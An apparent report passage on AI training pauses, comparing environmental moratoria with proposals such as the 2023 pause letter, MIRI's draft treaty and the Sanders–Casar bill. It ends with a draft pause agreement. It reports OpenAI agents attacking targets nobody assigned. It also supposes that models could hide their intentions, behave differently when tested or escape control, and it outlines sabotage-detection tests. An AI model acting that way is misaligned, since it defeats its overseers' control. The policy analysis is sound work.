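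Legal form matters, but a successor is more likely to leave a pause alone if ending it would bring little money or political support. An interior secretary also closed the land around the Grand Canyon to new uranium claims, and that closure survived the change of government that ended the coal pause. Indonesia's forest freeze was only a presidential instruction, but the next president renewed it. Trump had campaigned on reviving coal and expanding gas exports, so the coal and gas export pauses were obvious targets.

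Obama and Biden also started their moratoria too late, each with about a year left in the president's term. The coal review needed three years, and the gas study left the Biden administration five weeks to take comments and turn the findings into policy. If the administration had begun the study in 2022, it could have finished in time to use the results in its own decisions, and perhaps to write them into a regulation.

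Supporters of a pause can also go to court. The law that required the Interior Department to explain why it stopped drilling also applies when an agency lifts a restriction. In the coal case, the judge restored the pause because the department had not properly studied the effects of ending it. But his ruling came more than five years after Zinke's order, and he could not make the department finish the original review.

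## What proposals to pause frontier AI training specify

No government has adopted a pause on frontier AI training, so there is no record of compliance to examine, only the terms that people have proposed. These range from a single sentence to a draft treaty. (Members of Congress have also used the word "moratorium" for nearly the opposite, in proposals to suspend state laws that restrict AI, such as the U.S. House of Representatives' *American Artificial Intelligence Leadership and Uniformity Act* (2025) and a ten-year version that the Senate rejected that year.)

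### Why computing power is the usual limit

An AI model contains billions of adjustable numbers. In a training run, specialized chips process huge amounts of text and other data, adjusting those numbers to make the model better at its task. A frontier run uses thousands of chips for weeks or months.

Researchers measure the size of a training run by the number of arithmetic operations the chips perform. For a language model, a common estimate is six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for each token (a fragment of text) it is trained on. A model with 300 billion parameters, trained on 6 trillion tokens, therefore takes about 10²⁵ operations. If each chip performed 400 trillion useful operations a second, 10,000 chips would need about 29 days.

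*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) argues for a limit on training compute because the amount can be stated exactly, frontier models require a great deal of it, and regulators can act on it before a dangerous model exists. Tests of a finished model come later and can miss dangers that nobody thought to test for. The paper is not neutral, since one of its authors founded the campaign group PauseAI, but the European Union's AI law also uses a similar threshold.

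Computing power is only a rough guide to danger, and any fixed threshold goes out of date as training methods improve. If the computing needed for a given level of ability halves every eight months, then after a two-year pause a company that stayed just under the limit could train a model that would have needed eight times as much computing at the start. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that experts revise the threshold, using tests to see when models reach a given level of performance with less computing. Without such revisions, the pause would slow the growth of AI's abilities but not stop it.

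### The six months of 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from technology, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. More than 1,000 people signed it at first, including Elon Musk and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak. They asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include "all key actors", and they said governments should impose a moratorium if the labs could not arrange a pause quickly. Senator Bernie Sanders later quoted the letter's main demand in a U.S. Senate bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026).

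The signatories also wanted the labs to use the pause to write shared safety protocols with outside experts, which independent auditors would check. But the letter gave no way to tell before training whether a system would be more powerful than GPT-4, and OpenAI had not published how much computing GPT-4 had taken. The letter also set a minimum length for the pause, "at least six months", but no condition for ending it.

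No major lab announced a pause. In April Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, but he complained that the letter lacked technical detail. In May Google said it was training Gemini, and in December it presented the largest version as better than GPT-4 on most tests. Musk, who had signed the letter, launched an AI company, xAI, in July.

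Some of the work went ahead anyway. In July 2023 seven companies promised the White House that outsiders would test their models before release. In September, as the six months were ending, Anthropic published a policy promising to pause training or delay releases if its models outpaced its safeguards. OpenAI and Meta made similar promises in 2025, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, published by Sen. Bernie Sanders' office.

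These promises are conditional moratoria, and each company judges whether its own condition has been met. In August 2026 Sanders wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that AI had reached the critical point, and asked them to keep their promises. His office complained in early September that none of the three had taken meaningful steps to do so.

### Two conditions and no date

The Future of Life Institute's second statement, published in October 2025, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until most scientists agreed that it would be developed safely and kept under control, and until the public strongly supported going ahead. The statement consisted of one sentence and a short preamble, and its signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

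The statement uses the word "prohibition", but it includes conditions for lifting it, so the proposal is a moratorium in the sense used here. It would continue by default until there was a scientific consensus and enough public support. An opinion poll could measure public support, though the statement gives no figure for how much is enough. Nobody has the job of declaring a scientific consensus, and the Overshoot Commission's proposal to wait for "adequate" rules on geoengineering has the same difficulty.

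The statement's preamble described superintelligence as AI that could significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. A company rarely knows in advance exactly what a training run will produce, so the statement does not identify which runs would have to stop. It works better as a declaration of what the signatories want than as a rule for inspectors to apply.

### Plans for enforcement

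Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned that superintelligence could cause human extinction, supplied many of these missing details in a draft treaty in November 2025. The United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitored those between 10²² and 10²⁴. That ceiling is about a twentieth of the usual outside estimate of the computation used to train GPT-4. People could keep using existing AI applications.

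Members would also have to put any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, a leading AI chip of 2023, in a facility that inspectors could monitor. At the speed assumed earlier, 16 chips would take about five years to reach the ceiling, so a small hidden cluster would be little use. The treaty would also restrict research, because better training methods could make the ceiling obsolete. The treaty has no end date and would last until AI development could proceed without catastrophic risk. The researchers admit that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

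Al Ramiah and colleagues drew most of their enforcement methods from earlier work at MIRI. Some involve changing the chips themselves:

- a cap on the number of operations a chip can contribute to a run
- a license that the owner must renew to keep the chip working
- a fixed set of chips that can exchange data only with each other, to keep them from forming a larger cluster

Other methods work through the supply chain. They include a global register of chips, identity checks on buyers, export controls and limits on production. The paper compares the system to taxation, in which governments set the rules, collect some of what people owe before they can spend it, and audit them afterward. The paper acknowledges that several of the methods, especially the changes to hardware, are not ready to use.

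The proposals describe the halt as temporary, but they focus on how to stop training and do not specify when it should resume. They mention 10²⁵ operations as a common starting point for a compute threshold, without adopting it.

### The Sanders–Casar bill

On September 23, 2026, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would permanently ban superintelligence and place a moratorium on other advanced AI. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the moratorium would cover systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. That threshold is ten times MIRI's ceiling, but dozens of existing models exceed it.

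The moratorium would begin immediately and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that companies would also have to submit plans before development and get final approval before public release.

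*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary by Sanders and Casar, sets out the penalties. A person who broke or evaded the rules could spend up to 20 years in prison, and a company could face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution. The department would monitor frontier systems at every stage. But the moratorium would start before the department existed, so enforcement would probably depend at first on the threat of prosecution.

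The ban may cover more than its name implies. The sponsors' summary defines superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains or tasks. Some systems already on the market arguably fit that description, though none comes close to outperforming everyone at nearly everything, as the October 2025 statement required. According to Stan, the bill itself defines superintelligence more narrowly, as a system that beats human performance in most domains or tasks. The sponsors also count as superintelligence any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

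The bill sets no end date for the moratorium. An administration that disliked the moratorium could end it quickly by hiring staff and issuing weak rules, and one that liked it could prolong it by leaving posts empty.

*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) describes the bill as unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, although several employees of AI companies had endorsed it. The bill did not yet have a number the day it was introduced. Its sponsors will have to reintroduce it if it does not pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027.

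### Calls for a slower pace

Earlier in 2026, executives of AI companies said they might support a pause if everyone joined. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he would support one if he knew that other countries and companies would also stop. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down on a similar condition. In 6abc's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei calls for stronger regulation of AI*, he said that countries and labs would all have to agree. According to Semafor, Anthropic wrote in June that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development because its models were increasingly able to design their own successors.

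Fortune (2026) reported that in July, more than 1,200 employees of leading labs asked the U.S. government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that became necessary. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

On September 12, 2026, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models, though progress would "still seem fast". According to Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, Amodei had once thought the 2023 letter premature because models of that time could not act as coherent agents. He changed his mind because AI systems were now helping to build their successors, and a group of OpenAI's AI agents had attacked targets nobody had told them to attack.

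His plan, as ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) describes it, has three main parts:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee, with an office, a badge and a laptop.
2. The companies coordinate with help from the United States and other democratic governments, which also regulate them.
3. Those governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, including China.

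Isaac (2026) reported in *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* that Altman, Musk and Hassabis agreed on the need for a slower pace. Altman said pacing did not mean stopping. He expected progress to remain rapid, but slower than it could be, because safety work such as monitoring has significant costs. The Business Times noted in *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* (2026) that it was unclear how far the companies would go.

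Anthropic and OpenAI have mostly carried out the first part. Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators permanent access (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*), and OpenAI made the same commitment. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that six people from the evaluation group METR had this access. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) described agreements with four outside groups. That month, Amodei (2026) proposed principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* and listed voluntary steps that Anthropic had taken.

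Governments have done less. California Governor Gavin Newsom signed an order to speed up a state law on independent oversight of AI companies. After President Trump met Xi Jinping in September, the United States and China announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios. In November Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were necessary but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).

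Amodei therefore proposes slowing down rather than pausing. So far the companies have delivered outside scrutiny but no visible slowdown. In November Anthropic released a model that set a record on an AI capabilities index kept by the research group Epoch AI, and scored above the earlier trend. This does not rule out a slowdown, because Anthropic may have trained much of the model before September, and outsiders cannot know how fast it would otherwise have moved.

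Slowing AI development is more like setting a fishing quota than closing a fishery. A quota needs a unit, such as tonnes of cod, and a number. The executives' public statements of support included neither, so there is no agreed way to tell whether a company has kept its word. Possible measures include operations per training run, the time between releases, and how much of its own research a company hands over to AI.

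### Who objects, and why

Trump has described AI as a race that the United States must win. At the United Nations in September, he repeated his opposition to what he called a "globalist scheme to control" it. The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* reports that he blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerated concerns about the technology. The most common objection to sweeping restrictions is that China would continue while American companies waited. Casar acknowledged that, for this reason, some people in the industry oppose a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement. Sanders answers that the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated nuclear treaties. The bill would make an international ban a goal of U.S. policy, but its domestic moratorium would not depend on other countries' agreement.

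Mark Zuckerberg of Meta opposed a coordinated slowdown. ABC News reports that some technology leaders resented the suggestion that their companies could not ensure safety on their own. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, wants an enforceable deal with China. He praised Sanders and Casar for taking superintelligence seriously but preferred "a more measured approach" over their bill.

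Waiting would also do harm, as Amodei acknowledges. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, even a six-month delay would lead to many deaths. He still accepts some delay because he thinks the risks of moving too fast are serious.

Other critics distrust the people offering to slow down. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom. But he doubts that the industry should police itself, and notes that Anthropic is currently ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares to the public. If everyone slows down, a leading company may gain more than its rivals, who would have less chance to catch up. That is a reason to let someone else set the pace, but it doesn't show that a slower pace would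 be wrong.

### Pauses on data centers

The only pauses in this field that have taken effect are on the construction of data centers, the warehouses of computers that train and run AI models. Since August 2025, towns and counties in Missouri, Indiana, Georgia, North Carolina and elsewhere have temporarily stopped this construction. *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters*, a March 2026 article, reports that at least 11 states were considering similar policies.

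These are ordinary land-use moratoria, like the one at Lake Tahoe. A council typically stops accepting applications for six months to a year while its planners write rules on matters such as noise, water and electricity. St. Charles, Missouri, adopted one of the first, a one-year moratorium. The terms are usually clear because local officials have long experience with such measures. The moratoria lapse unless the council extends them.

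On November 3, 2026, voters in ten states considered 41 local measures to restrict data centers, by a CNBC count cited in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Voters sided with the industry only in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026). Data center opponents mostly complained about utility bills, water use and air pollution, so the results are weak evidence of support for a pause on AI training.

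Sen. Bernie Sanders had proposed a national version in March, which his office called "a reasonable pause to the development of AI" in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*. The U.S. Senate bill would stop the construction and upgrading of AI data centers, including those used to develop or run AI models at scale and certain densely powered or liquid-cooled sites above 20 megawatts. Companies could keep training models in their existing centers. The energy secretary could inspect sites and issue subpoenas, and the bill would ban exports of AI computing hardware to countries without comparable laws.

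This moratorium would last until Congress passed laws that met a long list of conditions and expressly ended it. The laws would have to provide for federal approval of AI products before release, protect workers from losing their jobs to AI, and ensure that new data centers did not raise electricity bills or worsen climate change. A later Congress could ignore the list and repeal the moratorium with an ordinary law, but if Congress did nothing, the moratorium would continue.

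### What each proposal leaves blank

| Proposal | What it specifies | What it leaves blank |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 letter | All labs; a minimum of six months; shared safety protocols | How to compare a planned system with GPT-4; how to verify the pause; what ends it |
| October 2025 statement | Two conditions for lifting the prohibition | Which training runs stop; who judges the conditions; research; verification |
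| MIRI draft treaty | Limits on computing and research; monitored facilities; a coalition led by the United States and China | An end date |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | Ways to limit and track computing power | The final threshold; the length of the pause; what ends it |
| Sanders–Casar bill | A threshold of 10²⁵ operations; penalties; a new department and its rules | An end date; how to detect violations before the department is running |
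| Amodei's September call | Outside evaluators; coordination among companies and governments | How much slower; how to measure it; for how long |
| Federal data-center bill | Buildings covered; conditions for lifting; inspections | Any limit on training in existing centers; an end date |
| Typical local data-center moratorium | A place, an end date and rules to write | Any limit on training |

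## Which lessons carry over to AI training

Proposals to pause AI training mostly omit the provisions whose absence caused trouble in earlier moratoria, such as a checkable condition for ending the pause. Whether the omission would cause the same trouble depends on how closely training a model resembles fishing, mining or planting a new crop.

### Where the comparison holds

North Sea herring recovered once fishing stopped, but a year without large training runs would not by itself make any model safer. An AI pause is therefore closer to the Swiss moratorium on GM crops than to a fishing closure. It could succeed only if people used the time to do research and write new rules, and then based a decision on them.

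Few companies can train frontier models, which should help a pause, because the soy moratorium and the Arctic fishing agreement each depended on a small group. But the leading AI companies are based in rival states and have already spent heavily on chips and data centers. They are therefore more like the deep-sea mining companies, which had paid for years of surveys, than the Arctic fleets, which had no fishery to give up.

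Governments may still have more reason to comply with an AI pause than with a fishing closure. A boat that breaks a closure keeps its whole catch and bears only part of the damage, whereas a country that loses control of an AI system could be destroyed along with everyone else. Carlsmith (2026), who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, gives an example in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*. The chance of human extinction is 50% if a country builds superintelligence before its rival, 60% if the rival builds it first, and 10% if neither hurries. The country should race if it expects its rival to race, but if it expects its rival to wait, racing adds 40 percentage points to the risk.

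Suppose the country values a world it leads at 1 and extinction at 0. Racing alone is then worth 0.5, and waiting is better if the country values a world that neither side leads at more than about 0.56. The choice therefore depends heavily on what each government expects the other to do. The percentages are illustrative, and Carlsmith concedes that the argument fails if one government does not believe in the danger.

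Governments can monitor chips more easily than most boats. Advanced chips depend on a few companies, such as ASML in the Netherlands and TSMC in Taiwan, so governments could withhold something every developer needs, as the soy traders did. Algorithms, the methods for training and running models, are much harder to monitor. The Soviet Union hid illegal whaling for years even though whaling required ships, while a secret team improving algorithms needs only researchers and some computers.

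Better algorithms let an outsider catch up with fewer chips. Carlsmith cites a 2024 estimate that the computing needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months, with a likely range of five to 14 months. The table applies those rates to an outsider that starts with the leader's methods and keeps improving them while the leader does not.

| Outsider's share of the leader's computing power | Years to catch up, halving every 5 months | Every 8 months | Every 14 months |
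|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| 10% | 1.4 | 2.2 | 3.9 |
| 1% | 2.8 | 4.4 | 7.8 |

At the middle rate, only an outsider with more than a third of the leader's computing power could catch up during a twelve-month pause, and a project that large would be hard to hide. Over a decade, even a small hidden cluster could be enough to catch up. Carlsmith concludes that a large coalition could probably sustain a pause for at least a few years, but doubts it could do so for decades. A pause might slow algorithmic research by leaving less computing power for experiments, but AI systems that do research could speed it up.

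Existing AI models would probably remain available during a pause, since most proposals let people keep using them. This would make the pause much cheaper for companies and their customers. The federal coal-leasing pause similarly let companies keep mining under old leases. But an existing model can also help to design its successor, and an old coal lease has no comparable use. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that, according to the evaluation group METR, AI may be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic.

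### Comparing the clocks

METR also measures the length of tasks that AI models can complete, based on how long the tasks take skilled people. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. The best model's time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) estimated that the time horizon was doubling every 3.6 months and had reached as much as 27 hours. At that rate, it would grow tenfold in twelve months.

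| Work done during an earlier pause | Time it took | Doublings in that time |
|---|---|---|
| Drilling safety rules after the Deepwater Horizon explosion | Just over 5 months | 1.5 |
| The national commission's report on the explosion | Almost 9 months | 2.4 |
| EU review of neonicotinoids | Almost 5 years | 16 |
| Swiss research on GM crops, from the vote to the final report | 6 years 9 months | 22.5 |
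| The formula for safe whale catches | More than 8 years | More than 26 |

The table shows how quickly a study of today's models could become out of date if training continued, though its lower rows are not forecasts. Nobody can extend the trend to 22.5 doublings, which would turn a 27-hour task into about 80,000 years of full-time work. Swiss researchers faced the problem of outdated studies when gene editing arrived just as they finished their trials of older GM crops. An effective pause would keep the models under study at the frontier, so rapid progress strengthens the case for one, but it also increases what a developer outside the pause could gain by continuing to train.

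The doubling time of METR's time horizons is better established than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed the data while allowing for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), only five of the 31 longest tasks in an earlier version of the test had measured human times, and the rest had estimates.

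Tenfold increases in AI time horizons are also not all equally difficult. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) examined 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from three minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours.

The horizon is also a poor guide to work that a computer cannot check. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares extrapolations of METR's results with data on real work inside two AI companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's own figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A model can therefore succeed on tidy test tasks and be much less useful on messy ones, though it need not be good at everything to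 be dangerous.

Finally, a pause would change the trend. Models improved this quickly while companies were adding chips and training larger models, and nobody has measured how fast models would improve if companies did neither. The tenfold figure describes a year without a pause, so it cannot show how much progress a pause would prevent.

### Brief pauses and endless ones

Some critics argue that moratoria on new technologies either end quickly or become permanent bans, and that an AI pause would probably become permanent. A model might hide its intentions even from a careful examiner, so if companies had to prove their models safe before resuming training, they might never be able to.

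The environmental record supports much of this. The coal-leasing pause first lasted 14 months, too short to complete its review, while Canada's cod closure, planned for two years, lasted 32, and the Swiss moratorium will have lasted 25. But Maryland reopened its striped bass fishery when the number of young fish passed a threshold set in advance, and the United States and Mexico ended their drilling pause once they had agreed on rules for shared reservoirs. A pause can end on its original terms if people can tell when they have met those terms, or if the parties expect to resume the paused activity.

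A demand for proof of safety would meet neither condition. Members of the Swiss ethics committee who opposed any release of GM plants wanted more certainty than research could provide. Carlsmith, who thinks AI could cause human extinction, also warns against very high absolute standards for lifting a pause, because waiting has its own risks. He would replace a single pause with a series of steps, each with a safety standard that companies could realistically meet.

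### Safety research and displaced work

Another objection is that a pause would harm the safety research it is meant to allow. Engineers learn to make a complex system safe by building it, finding mistakes and correcting them. During a pause, they could test their ideas only on existing models, which may lack the abilities that would make later models dangerous.

The objection that safety researchers need larger models to study was stronger in 2023, when GPT-4 was the best model available. Models can now complete some tasks that would take a skilled person more than a day, so researchers have much more to study without training anything larger. Still, the record gives the objection some support. Scientists near the Grand Canyon needed working mines to measure the effects of mining, and seabed mining companies waiting for rules spent less on surveys than they had projected. AI companies might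 also cut safety research if they had no new model to prepare for release.

Critics also expect AI training to move to countries with weaker rules. Drilling rigs left the Gulf of Mexico in 2010, and The Metals Company turned to the United States when the Seabed Authority did not let it mine. Soy farmers in the Amazon had less reason to move, because they could plant on open pasture nearby. An AI company that wanted to leave would need a foreign data center with enough chips and electricity, and governments could detect such a data center and perhaps block it. The company's researchers could move much more easily and take their knowledge of algorithms with them.

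### Stored-up progress

If chips keep accumulating and algorithms keep improving during a pause, model capabilities could jump when it ends. Suppose that over a twelve-month pause a company could triple the computing power available for its largest run, while better algorithms made each operation 2.8 times as effective. The first run after the pause could then use 8.4 times the effective computing power of the last run before it. Without the pause, the company might have reached that level in several smaller steps and found different problems at each. The new model would be no more capable than without a pause, but people would have less time to adapt to it.

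Fishing closures tend to shrink fleets, as they did the Dutch herring fleet, because idle boats cost money. During a pause in AI training, however, companies would still use their chips to run existing models, so they would have good reason to keep buying more.

How much algorithms would improve during a pause is less certain. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) argues that AI labor has already roughly doubled the speed of progress without a shortage of computing power for experiments, but he thinks a shortage could still slow progress later. Some useful algorithms may also work only in very large training runs, in which case researchers would not discover them during a pause.

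Governments could reduce the jump by raising the limit on training in stages, much as managers reopened the North Sea herring fishery area by area. But companies that had waited a year would press ministers to skip the early stages, and ministers can overrule cautious advice, as Canada's ministers did on cod.

### Forgotten precedents

States have sometimes given up powerful technologies, though people who think a pause impossible often assume they never do. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas collected examples in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022). Governments considered or began between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programs and abandoned most of them. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union dropped plans for weapons that would have spread radioactive dust. Maas argues that such cases are easy to overlook because historians write little about weapons that nobody built and may wrongly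 assume they would never have worked.

This corrects one bias but leaves a problem that also affects the environmental cases. Those who held back often gave up little by doing so, as with deep-sea mining in the decades after 1969. Some of Maas's examples also ended because of cost or political infighting, though he finds a few in which concern about risk, treaty commitments or public pressure seems to have mattered.

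Maas warns against too much optimism about restraining AI. Restraint was easier when a technology took years to develop and earned nothing in the meantime, or when one institution controlled it. AI companies earn money from each new model, and several of them compete. His examples are also mostly of technologies that governments dropped for good or delayed without a schedule, so they are better evidence that states can stop a technology than that they can pause it for a year and resume on agreed terms.

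### How much a year has to achieve

Carlsmith estimates how much a pause would have to reduce the risk of catastrophe to justify the delay. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, or 0.75%. Even if safe superintelligence would immediately prevent all those deaths, a year's delay would be worthwhile for people now alive if it cut their risk of dying in an AI catastrophe by more than 0.75 percentage points. He puts the yearly risk to civilization's survival from other causes, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics, at 0.1%, so if the goal is for civilization to survive, a reduction of 0.1 percentage points would be enough.

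He thinks the first years of a pause would easily achieve this, because researchers would start with the easiest problems. That is plausible if the initial risk is high, but nobody has measured how much a year of safety research reduces it. The environmental record gives reason for doubt, because a pause can end with the research unfinished or ignored. As in the option-value example, a year of delay that changes no decision has no benefit to offset the harm it does.

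The estimate also leaves out harm the pause itself might cause. Carlsmith worries most that enforcing an international pause would concentrate power in one government or a single joint AI project. Democratic countries could also lose their lead to authoritarian ones. No fishing or logging moratorium carried comparable risks, so the record gives little guidance about them.

### A twelve-month pause, clause by clause

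Herzog and Parson collected 18 proposals for a moratorium on climate engineering and found that most did not say what benefit it would bring or how. A short AI pause could avoid that fault with six clauses. The figures in this draft are illustrative:

1. **Scope.** Nobody in a participating country may use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model, including any earlier training of the same model. The limit falls by 8% a month. Runs already under way get no exemption.
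2. **Research.** Anyone may study existing models. An international board may permit up to five larger runs to answer safety questions that existing models cannot. Nobody may sell the resulting models or use them for other work.
3. **Deliverables.** Before the pause begins, AI companies pay 2% of their previous year's spending on computing into a research fund, and the board chooses the projects. By the ninth month, researchers deliver a system for detecting sabotage by AI models, and inspectors deliver a register of AI chips.
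4. **Reopening.** The limit may triple every four months once the detection system has passed a published test and inspectors have located 95% of the chips. In the test, two independent teams each have the most capable existing models attempt sabotage 60 times. The system must catch every attempt and raise false alarms on fewer than 1% of ordinary tasks.
5. **Default.** If nobody has met the reopening condition after twelve months and governments have agreed on nothing else, the limit triples once, under inspection, and stays there. The whole agreement expires after three years unless governments renew it.
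6. **Withdrawal.** A country may leave after giving 90 days' public notice and its reasons. Inspectors stay until the notice ends.

The scope clause covers runs already under way to avoid the kind of exemption that weakened Indonesia's forest freeze. It would also discourage companies from starting large runs between the announcement and the first day of the pause, much as boats may have fished more around the Phoenix Islands before the closure there. The falling limit roughly offsets better algorithms if the computing needed for the same result halves every eight months. If it halves every five months, the limit should fall by 13% a month instead. A more basic objection is that the limit would not apply if a company made an existing model more capable by giving it better tools or more time to work on each problem.

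The research clause would give scientists training runs to study, just as scientists near the Grand Canyon needed working mines to study. An international board would issue the permits, so that no country could issue its own as Japan did for research whaling. But if a dangerous model could escape human control during training or testing, an approved run would carry much the same risk as a commercial one. Someone who expects that risk should reject the exemption and accept slower research.

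The Swiss program spent its first 16 months selecting projects. Choosing them before the pause begins would avoid that delay. Delivery in the ninth month would leave three months to run the test and make a decision. Nine months may be too short, however much money the fund has. Carlsmith hopes that AI systems will do much of the work of making later ones safe, because human researchers are scarce and slow. METR found that none of the AI-designed tests were useful, which suggests that, for now, people would have to do an important part of this work.

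Like the striped bass plan, the reopening clause sets a number before anyone knows the result. A system that caught only 95% of attempts would catch 60 in a row less than 5% of the time, so a pass would be fairly strong evidence that the true rate is higher. But this assumes that the planted attempts resemble real ones. Unlike young bass, companies could try to influence the result by tuning their systems to the test, and a model might behave differently if it recognized that it was being tested.

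Publishing the evidence would be difficult too. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying the information could help other developers. American companies would be even less willing to show their methods to a board with Chinese members. Carlsmith considers this one of the main obstacles to an international system for approving new models. A national regulator can examine trade secrets without passing them to competitors, but rival governments have no neutral authority that they trust to do the same. The draft limits testing to existing models to reduce this problem, so the tests would reveal less about how the next ones will behave.

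The default clause is a compromise between a pause that lapses completely and one that continues unchanged. Unlike the whaling moratorium, it would give both sides a reason to finish the work. Companies that wanted much larger runs would have to help meet the condition, and supporters of the pause would know that one increase would follow even if the condition was not met. With better algorithms, that increase would allow a run equivalent to about three times the largest one permitted at the start. The three-year expiry is based on the catch-up table and would also keep the new authority from becoming permanent without a vote. The strongest objection is that the default would let companies train larger models just after researchers had failed to show that they could detect sabotage, which is when a pause should continue if the danger is irreversible. Choosing this default means accepting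 some of that risk to avoid an indefinite pause in which outsiders could eventually overtake the companies bound by it.

If countries could leave without notice, the pause could collapse as quickly as the soy moratorium did. Leaving the Antarctic mining ban takes years, and no government is likely to wait that long to leave an AI agreement if it thinks a rival is secretly training a more powerful model. A ninety-day notice period would give inspectors time to investigate an accusation and other governments time to respond. But a government planning to cheat could ignore the notice period and expel the inspectors. Carlsmith thinks other countries might then have to threaten cyberattacks or military strikes on its data centers, which could start the kind of war that a safety agreement is supposed to help prevent.
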